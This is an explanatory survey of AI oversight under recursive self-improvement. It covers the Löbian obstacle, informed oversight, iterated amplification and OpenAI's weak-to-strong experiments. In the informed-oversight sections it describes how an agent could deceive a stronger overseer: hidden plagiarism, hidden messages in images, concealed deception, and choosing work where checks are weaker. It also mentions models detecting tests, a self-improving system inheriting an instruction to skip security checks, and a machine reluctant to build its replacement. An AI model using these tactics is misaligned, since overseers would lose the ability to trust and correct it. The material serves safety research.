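# Weak-to-strong and strong-to-weak oversight in recursive self-improvement

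## Who trains whom: two directions of supervision

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. At each turn, an existing model helps to build, train or test its successor, which is usually more capable. Part of this work is supervision, in which an overseer (a person or a model) judges, rewards, corrects or monitors another model. Supervision is weak-to-strong when the overseer is less capable than the model it supervises. It is strong-to-weak when the overseer is more capable, as parents are for most of the years in which a child's character forms. Recursive self-improvement pushes towards weak-to-strong supervision because the existing model has to help shape a more capable one.

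### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Most of the adjustment happens in pretraining. The developer feeds the network text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word (strictly the next token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that really came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit if the model gave the right word a probability of 1/2, and 2 bits if it gave it 1/4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 experts, puts the scale of pretraining at billions or trillions of examples and weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.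 No teacher grades the predictions, because the text itself contains the right answers. A model can therefore come out of pretraining with abilities that none of its later overseers has.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions with good answers or, for a medical model, a large collection of radiological images. The examples can come from people or from another model. Training on another model's outputs is called distillation, and the student is usually the smaller of the two models. Fine-tuning of this sort trains the model to imitate the examples, including any mistakes in them.

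In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from people who judge the answers, from another model trained to predict human judgements, or from a program that checks, for example, whether a sum is correct or a piece of code passes its tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits automatic checking with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics, but cautions that progress on tasks a program can mark does not imply progress on the rest of what is needed to build a better model.

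### What an overseer does

During training, the overseer uses labels, which give the model the right output, and rewards, which score the model's own output. Both change the model's weights. After training, the overseer audits the model by putting it through situations meant to bring out bad behaviour, and monitors it once it is in use. Audits and monitoring only provide information about the model, which someone then has to act on. Developers increasingly combine all of these methods, on the reasoning in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that a failure in one layer then does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in an audit is weaker evidence than it used to be.

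Each of these tools assumes an overseer who can tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. A reward from that reviewer would still change the model's weights, but nobody would know whether the change made the model better or worse.

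The difficulty is different for capability, which is what a model can do, and alignment, which is whether it does what people want. Two models may be equally good at finding a security hole in a bank's software, but one reports the hole while the other exploits it. Burns and colleagues treat alignment as the problem of steering models that are already capable, which gives a weak overseer some hope. A model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code follows the instructions. If so, the overseer only has to draw out that knowledge, not supply it. But training on a weak overseer's labels rewards the model for reproducing those labels, including the mistakes. Only experiments can show how much the model uses its own knowledge and how much it copies the overseer's errors.

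The distinction is also a reason for caution about strong overseers. A more capable model doesn't necessarily have good aims, and a capable teacher with bad aims is worse than a mediocre teacher.

### Turing's child and Good's machine

Alan Turing described strong-to-weak supervision of machines in 1950. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years and discarding nothing, might write a program that imitated an adult mind. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed imitating a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank paper. An experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. This would work like natural selection, but deliberately and faster.

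Turing proposed teaching partly by reward and punishment, which he defined without reference to feelings. Events that shortly precede a punishment become less likely to recur, and events that lead up to a reward become more likely. A present-day reinforcement learner fits that definition. Turing noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so *n* verdicts of right or wrong carry at most *n* bits. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows to learn it. Turing therefore wanted a second channel, a language in which the teacher could give orders.

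Turing expected the teacher to remain largely ignorant of what went on inside the pupil, while still being able to predict its behaviour to some extent. The teacher starts out much more intelligent than the pupil, but that alone does not let the teacher understand the inner workings of a mind formed by learning.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (I. J. Good, 1965) described the reverse arrangement. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. That conclusion holds only if the gains from each round remain large enough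 to drive the next, which the definition alone does not guarantee. Three years earlier, Good had considered whether machine intelligence has a ceiling and thought it more likely than not that it has none.

Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That condition is the important part for supervision, because people who cannot work out the controls themselves rely on the machine to tell them how to supervise it. Good left open how they would check its advice.

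Good's machine nevertheless starts as a pupil. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he expected its training to resemble a baby's, with demonstration and reinforcement first and conversation later. Its makers would then teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. By 1965 he had added that it would need ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly and it could later teach the instructor. The direction of supervision reverses somewhere between those lessons. Good noted that a selfish machine might then not wish to design its own replacement. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger, which would avoid the reluctance without making the machine less selfish.

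Turing also expected machines to overtake their teachers. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes a 1951 passage in which Turing thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. His child machine would start out weaker than its teacher, and several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would use that early period to form a model's character.

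### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Good's intelligence explosion remained a speculation for half a century. Parts of the process now run every day at AI companies, which disagree about what to call it. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, which the company had not yet achieved. Others apply the term to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). In that looser sense, recursive self-improvement is years old, since developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. AI now does more of the work, and by September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, under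 human supervision.

The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is a little misleading on either reading. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word only in a structural sense, for a process that feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes clear that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure without any single program rewriting its own code. Supervision can succeed or fail at each of those links. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) puts the most weight on the evaluator. Every such loop relies on some signal in place of human judgement, and the quality of that signal limits how far the loop can go.

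Human approval is the natural safeguard, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) explains why it may offer little protection. If AI does all the work and people merely approve each step, they may at some point no longer understand what they are approving, and let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program in a setting they know well, people will find it harder still to contradict a superhuman system that vouches for an even more capable one. Conitzer gives no data to support the comparison, but it correctly identifies the problem that human approval adds nothing when people have no independent way of judging.

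### Stronger at what?

A model can be the stronger of a pair at one task and the weaker at another. Suppose engineers plant 100 bugs in a program, and model A finds 80 of them while model B finds 60. Both models then judge whether each of 100 replies to customers sounds rude, and B agrees with a panel of human readers on 85 replies while A agrees on 70. If A oversees B, supervision is strong-to-weak when A reviews B's code and weak-to-strong when A grades the tone of B's replies. A has the higher average score, 75 against 72.5, so a developer who picked the overseer by overall score would choose A to oversee tone, even though B judges tone better. The capability gap, the difference in ability between overseer and overseen, therefore has to be measured on the task being supervised.

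Real models show the same unevenness. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether a model recognizes, without a hint, what kind of problem a piece of professional work contains. The two best performers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed the same 26 tasks, but Opus alone passed another 35 and GPT-5.4 alone passed another 21. The top scorer therefore failed 21 of the 47 tasks that the runner-up passed. In *AcademiClaw* (2026), a set of challenges from students, GPT-5.4's scores ranged from 49.4 in one category to 83.7 in another, a spread of 34.3 points, while only 8.8 points separated the best and worst models overall. On one task, moving a program from one machine-learning framework to another, GPT-5.4 scored 0 and every other model scored between 74 and 90. That zero could be the result of one bad run, but the spread across categories is harder to attribute to luck.

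*CompanionBench* (2026) measured emotional companionship skills and found no model that led on all of them. It reports each model's specialities relative to that model's own general level, so they do not establish that a generally weaker model would beat a stronger one at the weaker model's speciality. All three benchmarks also measure how well a model does a task, whereas an overseer has to judge how well another model did it. Judging is often easier, and Burns and colleagues observe that many schemes for supervising strong models depend on this. An overseer can be worse at writing code than the model it supervises and still catch a fault in that model's code.

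### The top of the chain

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study a chain of models in which each helps train the next. Trusted models oversee a stronger, untrusted model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of its own successor. Oversight is weak-to-strong at every step, and a fault missed at one step passes to the next. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

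An obvious remedy is to have stronger models supervise weaker ones as well. Once a stronger model exists, it can recheck the labels, code and tests that its predecessor produced, and correct the smaller or older models that still do part of the work. This raises the questions of how well a stronger model can correct weaker ones during self-improvement, and what that leaves unsupervised.

On any given task, the best model in the chain has no stronger model to supervise it. A model that leads at code can still be corrected on tone by a model that is better at tone, but a successor that leads at everything can only be supervised from below, by people, older models, and whatever tests they can devise. That successor will also build the next model. It may not be an independent check on its predecessor either, because if it inherited a blind spot in training, it may miss the same errors when it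 reviews the predecessor's work.

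## 2013 to 2018: early theory of trusting a successor and overseeing a weaker agent

I. J. Good imagined a machine that designs a successor cleverer than itself. Before building the successor, the machine would need a reason to trust it without being able to predict its choices. By 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, was treating this as a problem in mathematical logic. A few years later Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who went on to work at OpenAI, described how even an overseer smarter than the agent it trains can reward that agent for bad work. Both lines of research relied mostly on proofs and thought experiments, since no AI system of the time could have built a successor.

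### Approving a successor without predicting it

A parent agent cannot vet a smarter successor by working out what it would do in every situation, because if the parent could do that, the successor would not be smarter. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

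Trust is still possible under this principle. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not have predicted its moves, or they would have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations. *Vingean reflection* explains that they could therefore justifiably believe it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. Vingean reflection is this kind of abstract reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs one cannot predict, especially a mind similar to one's own. In the formal work, it becomes a rule that the successor's actions may appear only inside quantifiers. The parent may prove "every action the successor takes is safe", but not by going through the actions one at a time.

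This problem rarely arises in ordinary software verification. The institute's *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* compares a military drone with an AI system acting as a general. Engineers could use existing methods to check that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. The general must run a whole war, and much of its value comes from finding strategies that nobody thought of beforehand.

The standard theory of rational choice also gives little help, because an agent that maximises expected utility ranks its options by their consequences, and the consequences of building a successor include everything the successor would then do. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in work announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), therefore reviewed models in which agents use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs,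 but considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design can approve a successor of the same design, which can approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose that a parent and its successor both reason in the same proof system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. Each of them acts only when T proves that the action is safe. The parent can read the successor's code, and would like to argue as follows:

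1. The successor performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor performs is safe.

The argument does not list the successor's actions, so it satisfies the Vingean principle. Its first step follows from the code. The parent cannot prove the second step, even though it already relies on T's proofs when choosing its own actions. The parent reasons in T, so the step would have to be provable in T, and a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out.

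Löb's theorem states that if T proves □P → P, where □P means "T proves P", then T proves P. The derivation needs three facts about provability. First, if T proves X, then T proves □X. Second, T proves that if X and X → Y are theorems of T, then so is Y. Third, T proves □X → □□X. The derivation also needs a self-referring sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → P, which Gödel's methods supply for any P. It starts from the assumption that T proves □P → P.

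1. By construction, T proves L → (□L → P).
2. T can prove that it proves this, so it can also prove □L → □(□L → P), and from that □L → (□□L → □P).
3. T proves □L → □□L. Together with the previous line, this gives □L → □P.
4. The assumption □P → P turns this into □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and line 4 then yields P.

The derivation works whether or not P is true. Let P be "venting the reactor is safe". If T proves "if T proves that venting the reactor is safe, then it is safe", T also proves that venting the reactor is safe. If the parent's system proved the second step of the parent's argument for every possible action, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. If T is sound, it can prove that step only for actions it can already prove safe, so the parent must again check the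 successor's actions individually. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) summarizes the result by saying that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

The gap between trusting each of one's conclusions and trusting all of them can be very narrow. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent. It can even prove that it has such a proof for every finite set. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove that all its axioms together are consistent unless it is inconsistent, even though any contradiction would use only finitely many of them.

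An agent that relies on beliefs instead of proofs can still face the same obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into it once they admit self-referring sentences. Most formal models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. Using probabilities does not automatically help either. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* reports that many of the obstacles carry over straightforwardly to early probabilistic logics.

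### Partial remedies

A parent can avoid the theorem by reasoning in a stronger system than its successor does. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only an agent that uses a still weaker system. A lineage that starts with ten such layers can therefore hand over only ten times. Each generation also accepts fewer axioms than its parent, which conflicts with the aim of self-improvement.

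One family of techniques leaves the number of remaining layers unspecified, so that parent and successor can share the same axioms. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar tried to implement one of these techniques, model polymorphism, in HOL, a logic that existing theorem provers use. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), they met difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory. The most important came from HOL's own polymorphism, a feature that lets one statement cover many types of object. This modest result is one of the few from the period that came from trying to implement the theory.

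*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* replaces a proof of safety with a weaker requirement: the parent accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor cannot lose in fewer steps than the parent itself. Suppose a parent that makes no losing move of its own could still lose through its successors, and that the quickest such loss takes *n* steps. The handover is the first step, so the successor must lose in *n* − 1. This contradicts the parent's proof that the successor could not lose in fewer than *n*, so the parent never loses if the axioms of arithmetic are sound. The parent can also accept an exact copy of itself, because the copy cannot lose faster than the original. The parent never has to prove that its own proofs are sound, because only the person analysing it from outside needs to assume this. But it must be able to prove how the successor compares with itself, which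 may be hard when the successor is cleverer and built differently.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, argues that delegation is difficult because the parent must affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make. Accepting a single judgement about one action is comparatively easy. A machine could avoid the problem by never rewriting certain parts of its own code. The parent could also insist on seeing each proof and checking it mechanically, which requires no trust in the successor. Both measures leave some part of the system permanently unimproved, and the parent has to stay involved for as long as the successor acts.

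*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two weaker logics that avoid the obstacle and argues that they still give a defensible picture of human-like knowledge and belief. Any such logic has to give up one of the standard conditions on belief, because the derivation of the obstacle relies on them. None of these remedies achieves what MIRI originally wanted, a parent that can justifiably conclude that a smarter successor reasons soundly because the successor reasons as the parent does and the parent reasons soundly.

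Developers accept a new model because it performs well on evaluations, but this performance is much weaker evidence about untested cases than about tested ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a corrupted benchmark led a self-improving system to tell its coding agent to skip a security check. Later generations inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

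### The informed oversight problem

Christiano's informed oversight problem suggests that oversight can remain difficult even when the overseer is smarter than the agent it oversees. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment, states the problem formally. A strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A produces an output *y*, whose true value to B is U(*y*). B usually cannot observe U(*y*) directly, so it gives A a reward B(*y*), its best estimate of U(*y*). Training pushes A towards the output with the highest expected reward, and B wants that to be the output with the highest expected true value.

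The two coincide if B(*y*) is an efficient estimate of U(*y*) relative to A. The term works as it does for financial markets, where a price is efficient relative to a trader if nothing the trader knows reveals that it is too high or too low. B's scores may be wrong, even badly wrong, so long as A cannot tell in which direction. In symbols, for every output A might produce,

E[U(*y*) − B(*y*) | what A knows] = 0.

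When this holds, A's expected reward for any output equals that output's expected true value, so A gets the most reward by doing good work. Otherwise, A can identify outputs that B overrates, and training rewards A for producing them.

The condition depends on whether A knows something about its own output that B does not, regardless of which is more intelligent. A can easily learn such a thing while producing the output. For example, B could outperform A on every test and still not know which book A had open while writing.

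In one example, a large Sudoku has many solutions, and B wants a partly filled grid that can be completed correctly. A finds a full solution and hands over part of it. To check that part, B has to find a way to complete it. B can solve Sudokus faster than A, but most of the solutions it finds will not match the squares A has filled in. A knows the grid can be completed because it has seen the full solution. If B rewards any grid without a visible clash, A can fill in squares that look plausible without solving the puzzle.

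The gap between producing and checking is much wider with one-way functions, which are quick to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. One example, SHA-256, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Suppose that B values a string *y* only if it is the SHA-256 output of some input made up of 111 followed by 128 further bits, *x*. A picks an *x* and computes *y* in a fraction of a second. B sees only *y*, and would have to search through about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of *x*. At a trillion attempts a second, trying them all would take around 10¹⁹ years, so it makes no practical difference if B is ten or even a thousand times as clever as A.

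A commenter on Arbital points out an easy fix for both cases: A can justify its answer by giving B the full Sudoku grid or the secret *x*. B can check either in moments and can refuse to reward an answer that comes without this justification.

The repair fails if B's preference is reversed, so that B wants a string that does *not* come from any short input of that form. An honest A can generate random bits, which will almost never be of the forbidden kind, but it has no short proof of this. A short proof exists only when the string is forbidden, namely the *x* that produced it, and an A that used *x* will not volunteer it. A request for cat pictures with no hidden messages raises the same difficulty. If B cannot detect the messages, it must score all the pictures alike, so it either rewards hidden messages or fails to reward clean pictures. The commenter adds that most real work has arguments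 on both sides, and that the hard part is getting A to supply the arguments against itself.

The most realistic example is plagiarism. B asks A for an original critical essay and gives A access to a library so large that B can read only a small fraction of the books. A copies a good essay from an obscure book. B may be a much better critic than A, but it scores the essay highly because the essay reads well. B can't judge originality from the text alone, because originality depends on how A produced the essay.

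A survey from MIRI, Taylor et al. (2016), soon listed Christiano's problem among its open problems: how to train reinforcement learners to take actions that intelligent overseers can meaningfully assess.

### Seeing the reasoning, or paying for an explanation

If B could see everything A considered while producing its output, B would have all of A's information and could form an efficient estimate. In the library example, a log of the books A opened might be enough. But A may have read the obscure volume during training and memorised it, in which case the log would not show it and the evidence would be somewhere in A's weights. B would then have to understand how A's mind works, whereas Arbital's entry calls for a solution that depends less on A's particular architecture. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. Overseers can read this reasoning,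 though experiments in 2026 found limits to what they can learn from it.

B could also reward A for explaining itself, by adding a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, shows why the two rewards conflict. In a made-up example, an honest essay earns 6 for quality, plus 1 for an explanation with little to reveal. A copied essay earns 8 if A keeps quiet. If A confesses, the essay earns 0 for quality and 5 for the informative confession. The totals are 7 for honesty, 8 for silent copying and 5 for copying and confessing, so A copies and keeps quiet. If the bonus is multiplied by four, honesty earns 10, silent copying still earns 8, and copying and confessing earns 20, so A copies in order to earn the bonus for confessing. No multiplier makes honesty the best choice, because it would have to be above 2 for honesty to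 beat silent copying and below 1.5 for honesty to beat copying and confessing.

Saunders proposes that B remember A's earlier explanations and use them to score each new essay before reading the explanation that comes with it. B then rewards the explanation only for new information. The first time A copies an essay and admits it, A gets 8 for the essay and 5 for the explanation. The next time, B knows the trick and A gets nothing. Each essay is a separate training episode, so A has no reason to sacrifice reward on one essay for the sake of a later one, and deceptive strategies should disappear as A explains them.

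This depends on explanations that generalise. "I copied page 40 of this book" helps B with one page, whereas an account of how A finds books that B is unlikely to read helps B with all such books. Saunders also concedes that A is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation, which makes explaining hard to learn, and that A may be able to deceive B for some time before it can explain how. The scheme also lets every trick work the first time, which is tolerable for essays but much less so for actions that nobody can undo.

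### Penalties scaled to the chance of detection

Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that a punishment should grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". Saunders applies this to informed oversight in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The overseer, B, can use an unreliable test for forbidden actions, as long as the test has some chance of catching them and the penalty is large enough to make up for those it misses.

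Let *G* be what A gains from an undetected violation, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. A violation has negative expected reward when

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* < 0, which means *F* > *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If the library holds 10,000 books, A copies from one of them, and B compares the essay with 100 books chosen at random, then the detection rate *p* is 1% and the penalty must exceed 99 times the gain. At a detection rate of 0.1%, it must exceed 999 times the gain. If A has an acceptable action with a reward of zero or more, it will prefer that action to any violation it knows about.

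B must not overestimate *p*. If B believes *p* is 1% when it is really 0.5%, a penalty of 99 times the gain still leaves A with an expected profit of half the gain from each violation. Underestimating *p* does not weaken deterrence, so Saunders suggests using a lower bound.

But heavy penalties also deter an honest agent from valuable work. Suppose that a good essay on Shakespeare earns 10, an essay on an obscure blog post earns 4, and the penalty for plagiarism is 1,000. Because so much has been written about Shakespeare, A estimates a 20% chance of accidentally echoing five books it has never read. If it does, B's sample of 100 will include at least one of them about 5% of the time. The expected penalty is 9.8, which leaves an expected net reward of only 0.2, so A writes about the blog post. A also has an incentive to choose work in which violations are harder to detect, which lowers *p*,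 so B must raise the penalty again.

Saunders assumes throughout that A correctly models the reward scheme, but a reinforcement learner that learns the rules only from experience may not. At a detection rate of 1%, an agent that has cheated 100 times has a 37% chance of never having been penalized, and until it is, training reinforces cheating.

The method extends beyond libraries. B could inspect randomly chosen parts of A's memory, or read randomly chosen pieces of advice about how A might be deceiving it. Generalising the method is delicate, because some possible pieces of advice might persuade B that a safe action is forbidden. Detection-scaled penalties work best where people can say in advance what a violation looks like and roughly how often a check would find it.

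### Iterated amplification

All of these schemes assume that the overseer starts out stronger than the agent, but human overseers will not keep that advantage forever. In *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a 2018 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagines an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that people cannot understand. They can either approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could have done for them.

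Christiano's proposed solution, iterated amplification, is a training loop meant to make the overseer more capable as the model improves. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) defines the composite system Amplify^H(X) as a human expert H working on a problem with several copies of the current model X.

1. H receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of X answer the smaller questions, and H combines their answers.
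3. X learns from the composite system, as it would otherwise have learned from H alone.
4. H starts again with copies of the improved X.

Suppose X can reliably find the risky clauses in one contract. H gives eight copies of X a contract each and combines their reports. X then learns to do in one pass what H and the eight copies did together. With eight copies of the new X, H can handle 64 contracts, and after another round, 512. At each step H and eight models oversee a single model, so supervision stays strong-to-weak even though the human becomes weaker than the model over time. By the end, Christiano says, the human's part is minimal, and several copies of the model in effect oversee its next version.

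The scheme assumes that several copies working together can solve problems better than one copy can. Otherwise, a single copy would gain nothing by learning from the composite. Contracts are easy to divide up, but it is less clear how to divide up a proof that depends on a single idea. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that the approach would fall short if hard problems need sudden insights that no tree of people consulting one another could reproduce.

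Errors can also cancel the gain from teamwork. If each copy reads its contract correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight are right only 66% of the time. H can assign several copies to each contract and compare their answers, but copies of one model are likely to misread the same clause. H also has to notice wrong answers, which becomes harder as the questions move beyond what H could have answered alone.

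Even a stronger composite has to train X well, which is the informed oversight problem again. In the interview, Christiano names training an AI with a smarter overseer as one of the two key steps in the analysis. The other is showing that a human plus several copies of an aligned model is itself aligned.

Hubinger examines a version in which the composite also inspects the model for deception each time the training target changes. This guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as the systems the model learned to imitate, but the model may find a more compact way of doing what those systems do and so become stronger than the overseer. It has to find such a way if the method is to compete with ordinary training. A deceptive model might also be able to hide its deception from a stronger overseer, because hiding deception may be easier than finding it. Hubinger expects the outcome to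 depend heavily on the overseer's tools for looking inside the model. Engels and colleagues quantified contests of this kind in 2025.

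## 2023: weak models are made to train strong ones

Christiano's amplification scheme tries to keep the overseer more capable than the model. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the overseer is less capable. They had a small language model label training examples for a much larger one, and measured how much of its ability the larger model showed despite the faulty labels. Their paper was the first from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company had set up that summer to find ways to control AI far smarter than people. The experiment began a line of work that continued into 2026.

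### Why a small model stands in for people

The team wanted to know how well people could supervise superhuman AI, but no such AI existed in 2023. Having one would not have been enough, because, as Burns pointed out in a preview talk, researchers who can't judge a model's work also can't measure whether they have aligned it. Most earlier research had therefore either studied the future problem directly through theory, with little chance to test ideas, or had people supervise models whose work they could still judge.

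Burns and colleagues studied the gap in ability between supervisor and AI at a lower level, where they knew the right answers. A small model stands in for the human supervisors, and a large model stands in for the superhuman AI. The test works with any two models of unequal ability and any task with known answers. It needs no human labellers, so researchers can repeat it quickly. Success would also be useful immediately, since developers could save a lot of human effort if a model at the level of GPT-3 could align GPT-4.

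Burns told the audience that it was hard to guess whether the large model would do better than its labels or imitate them. One listener predicted that it would get worse.

### The procedure and the performance gap recovered

All the language models came from the GPT-4 family and had gone through pretraining only, without any training as assistants. The largest used about ten million times as much computing in pretraining as the smallest. For each task, the researchers did the following:

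1. They split the training examples in half and fine-tuned a small model on the first half, using the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labelled the second half, which it had not seen before. Some of its labels were wrong.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels without showing it the true ones.
4. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

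They then tested all three models on new examples with known answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5, or 50%. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. These figures are close to the real ones. In a February 2024 talk, Pavel Izmailov, one of the lead researchers, gave accuracies of about 62% for a GPT-2-level supervisor and 90% for GPT-4 trained on true labels. The language tasks were yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%, so this supervisor was only about 12 points better than chance.

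Interpreting a PGR requires the scores it was calculated from. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a student that scores 61% also has a PGR of 0.5, though it has gained only one percentage point. If the ceiling is 90%, even a student with a PGR of 1 gets one question in ten wrong.

### Language tasks, chess and reward models

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of task and model size, but by very different margins.

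The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a review is positive. Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was tiny compared with the student. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and it was often above 50% for the largest students. The rise with student size was the most hopeful pattern in the study, because it suggests that a more capable student makes better use of the same poor labels.

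In chess, by contrast, PGR for any given supervisor fell as the student grew. Given the moves of a game up to some position, the model had to write out the single best next move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. After training on labels from a much weaker supervisor, some large students solved fewer puzzles than models of the same size with no fine-tuning. Their pretraining data included many games by good players, and the bad labels apparently overrode part of what they had learned.

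A listener at the preview talk had suspected something similar and asked whether the strong model would do better if it ignored the weak labels. Burns replied that the largest models could do many of the language tasks when prompted, that is, given instructions or a few examples with no change to their weights. Smaller models did much worse with prompting than with weak supervision. So for the most capable models on familiar tasks, part of a high PGR may reflect how easy the ability was to bring out by any method.

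The worst results came from reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align their models. A reward model supplies the scores for reinforcement learning, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT's on people's choices between pairs of replies. When a weak model supplied the preferences instead, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. In the worked example, a PGR of 10% would lift the student from 60% to 63%.

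Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They could not explain why students did so much worse at reward modeling than at the language tasks. Two features of the test make the result more worrying. First, the researchers measured only how accurately the reward model judged a fixed set of replies. They left out the reinforcement learning that would follow, in which an assistant could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as in the informed oversight problem. Second, the "true" labels were human preferences, so a student with a PGR of 1 would have matched what a large model can learn from human judges, but might still judge wrongly where they do.

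### How much the student copied

A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0. Unlimited data and perfect training would produce such a student, because the training penalises every departure from the supervisor's labels. Real fine-tuning uses limited data and stops after a few passes at most, so the student may learn the general task before it learns the supervisor's particular mistakes.

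This happened in the reward models. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy on true labels often rose at first, then began to fall before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by around 5 percentage points on reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking the true labels, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have. Izmailov said that, for the same reason, more data lowered PGR in some cases.

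The researchers also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A student that is always right agrees with it on exactly those 60. If a student agrees with it on 80, at least 20 of those shared answers must be wrong. In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had inherited some of its errors. Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. From 2024 onwards, researchers proposed theories to explain this.

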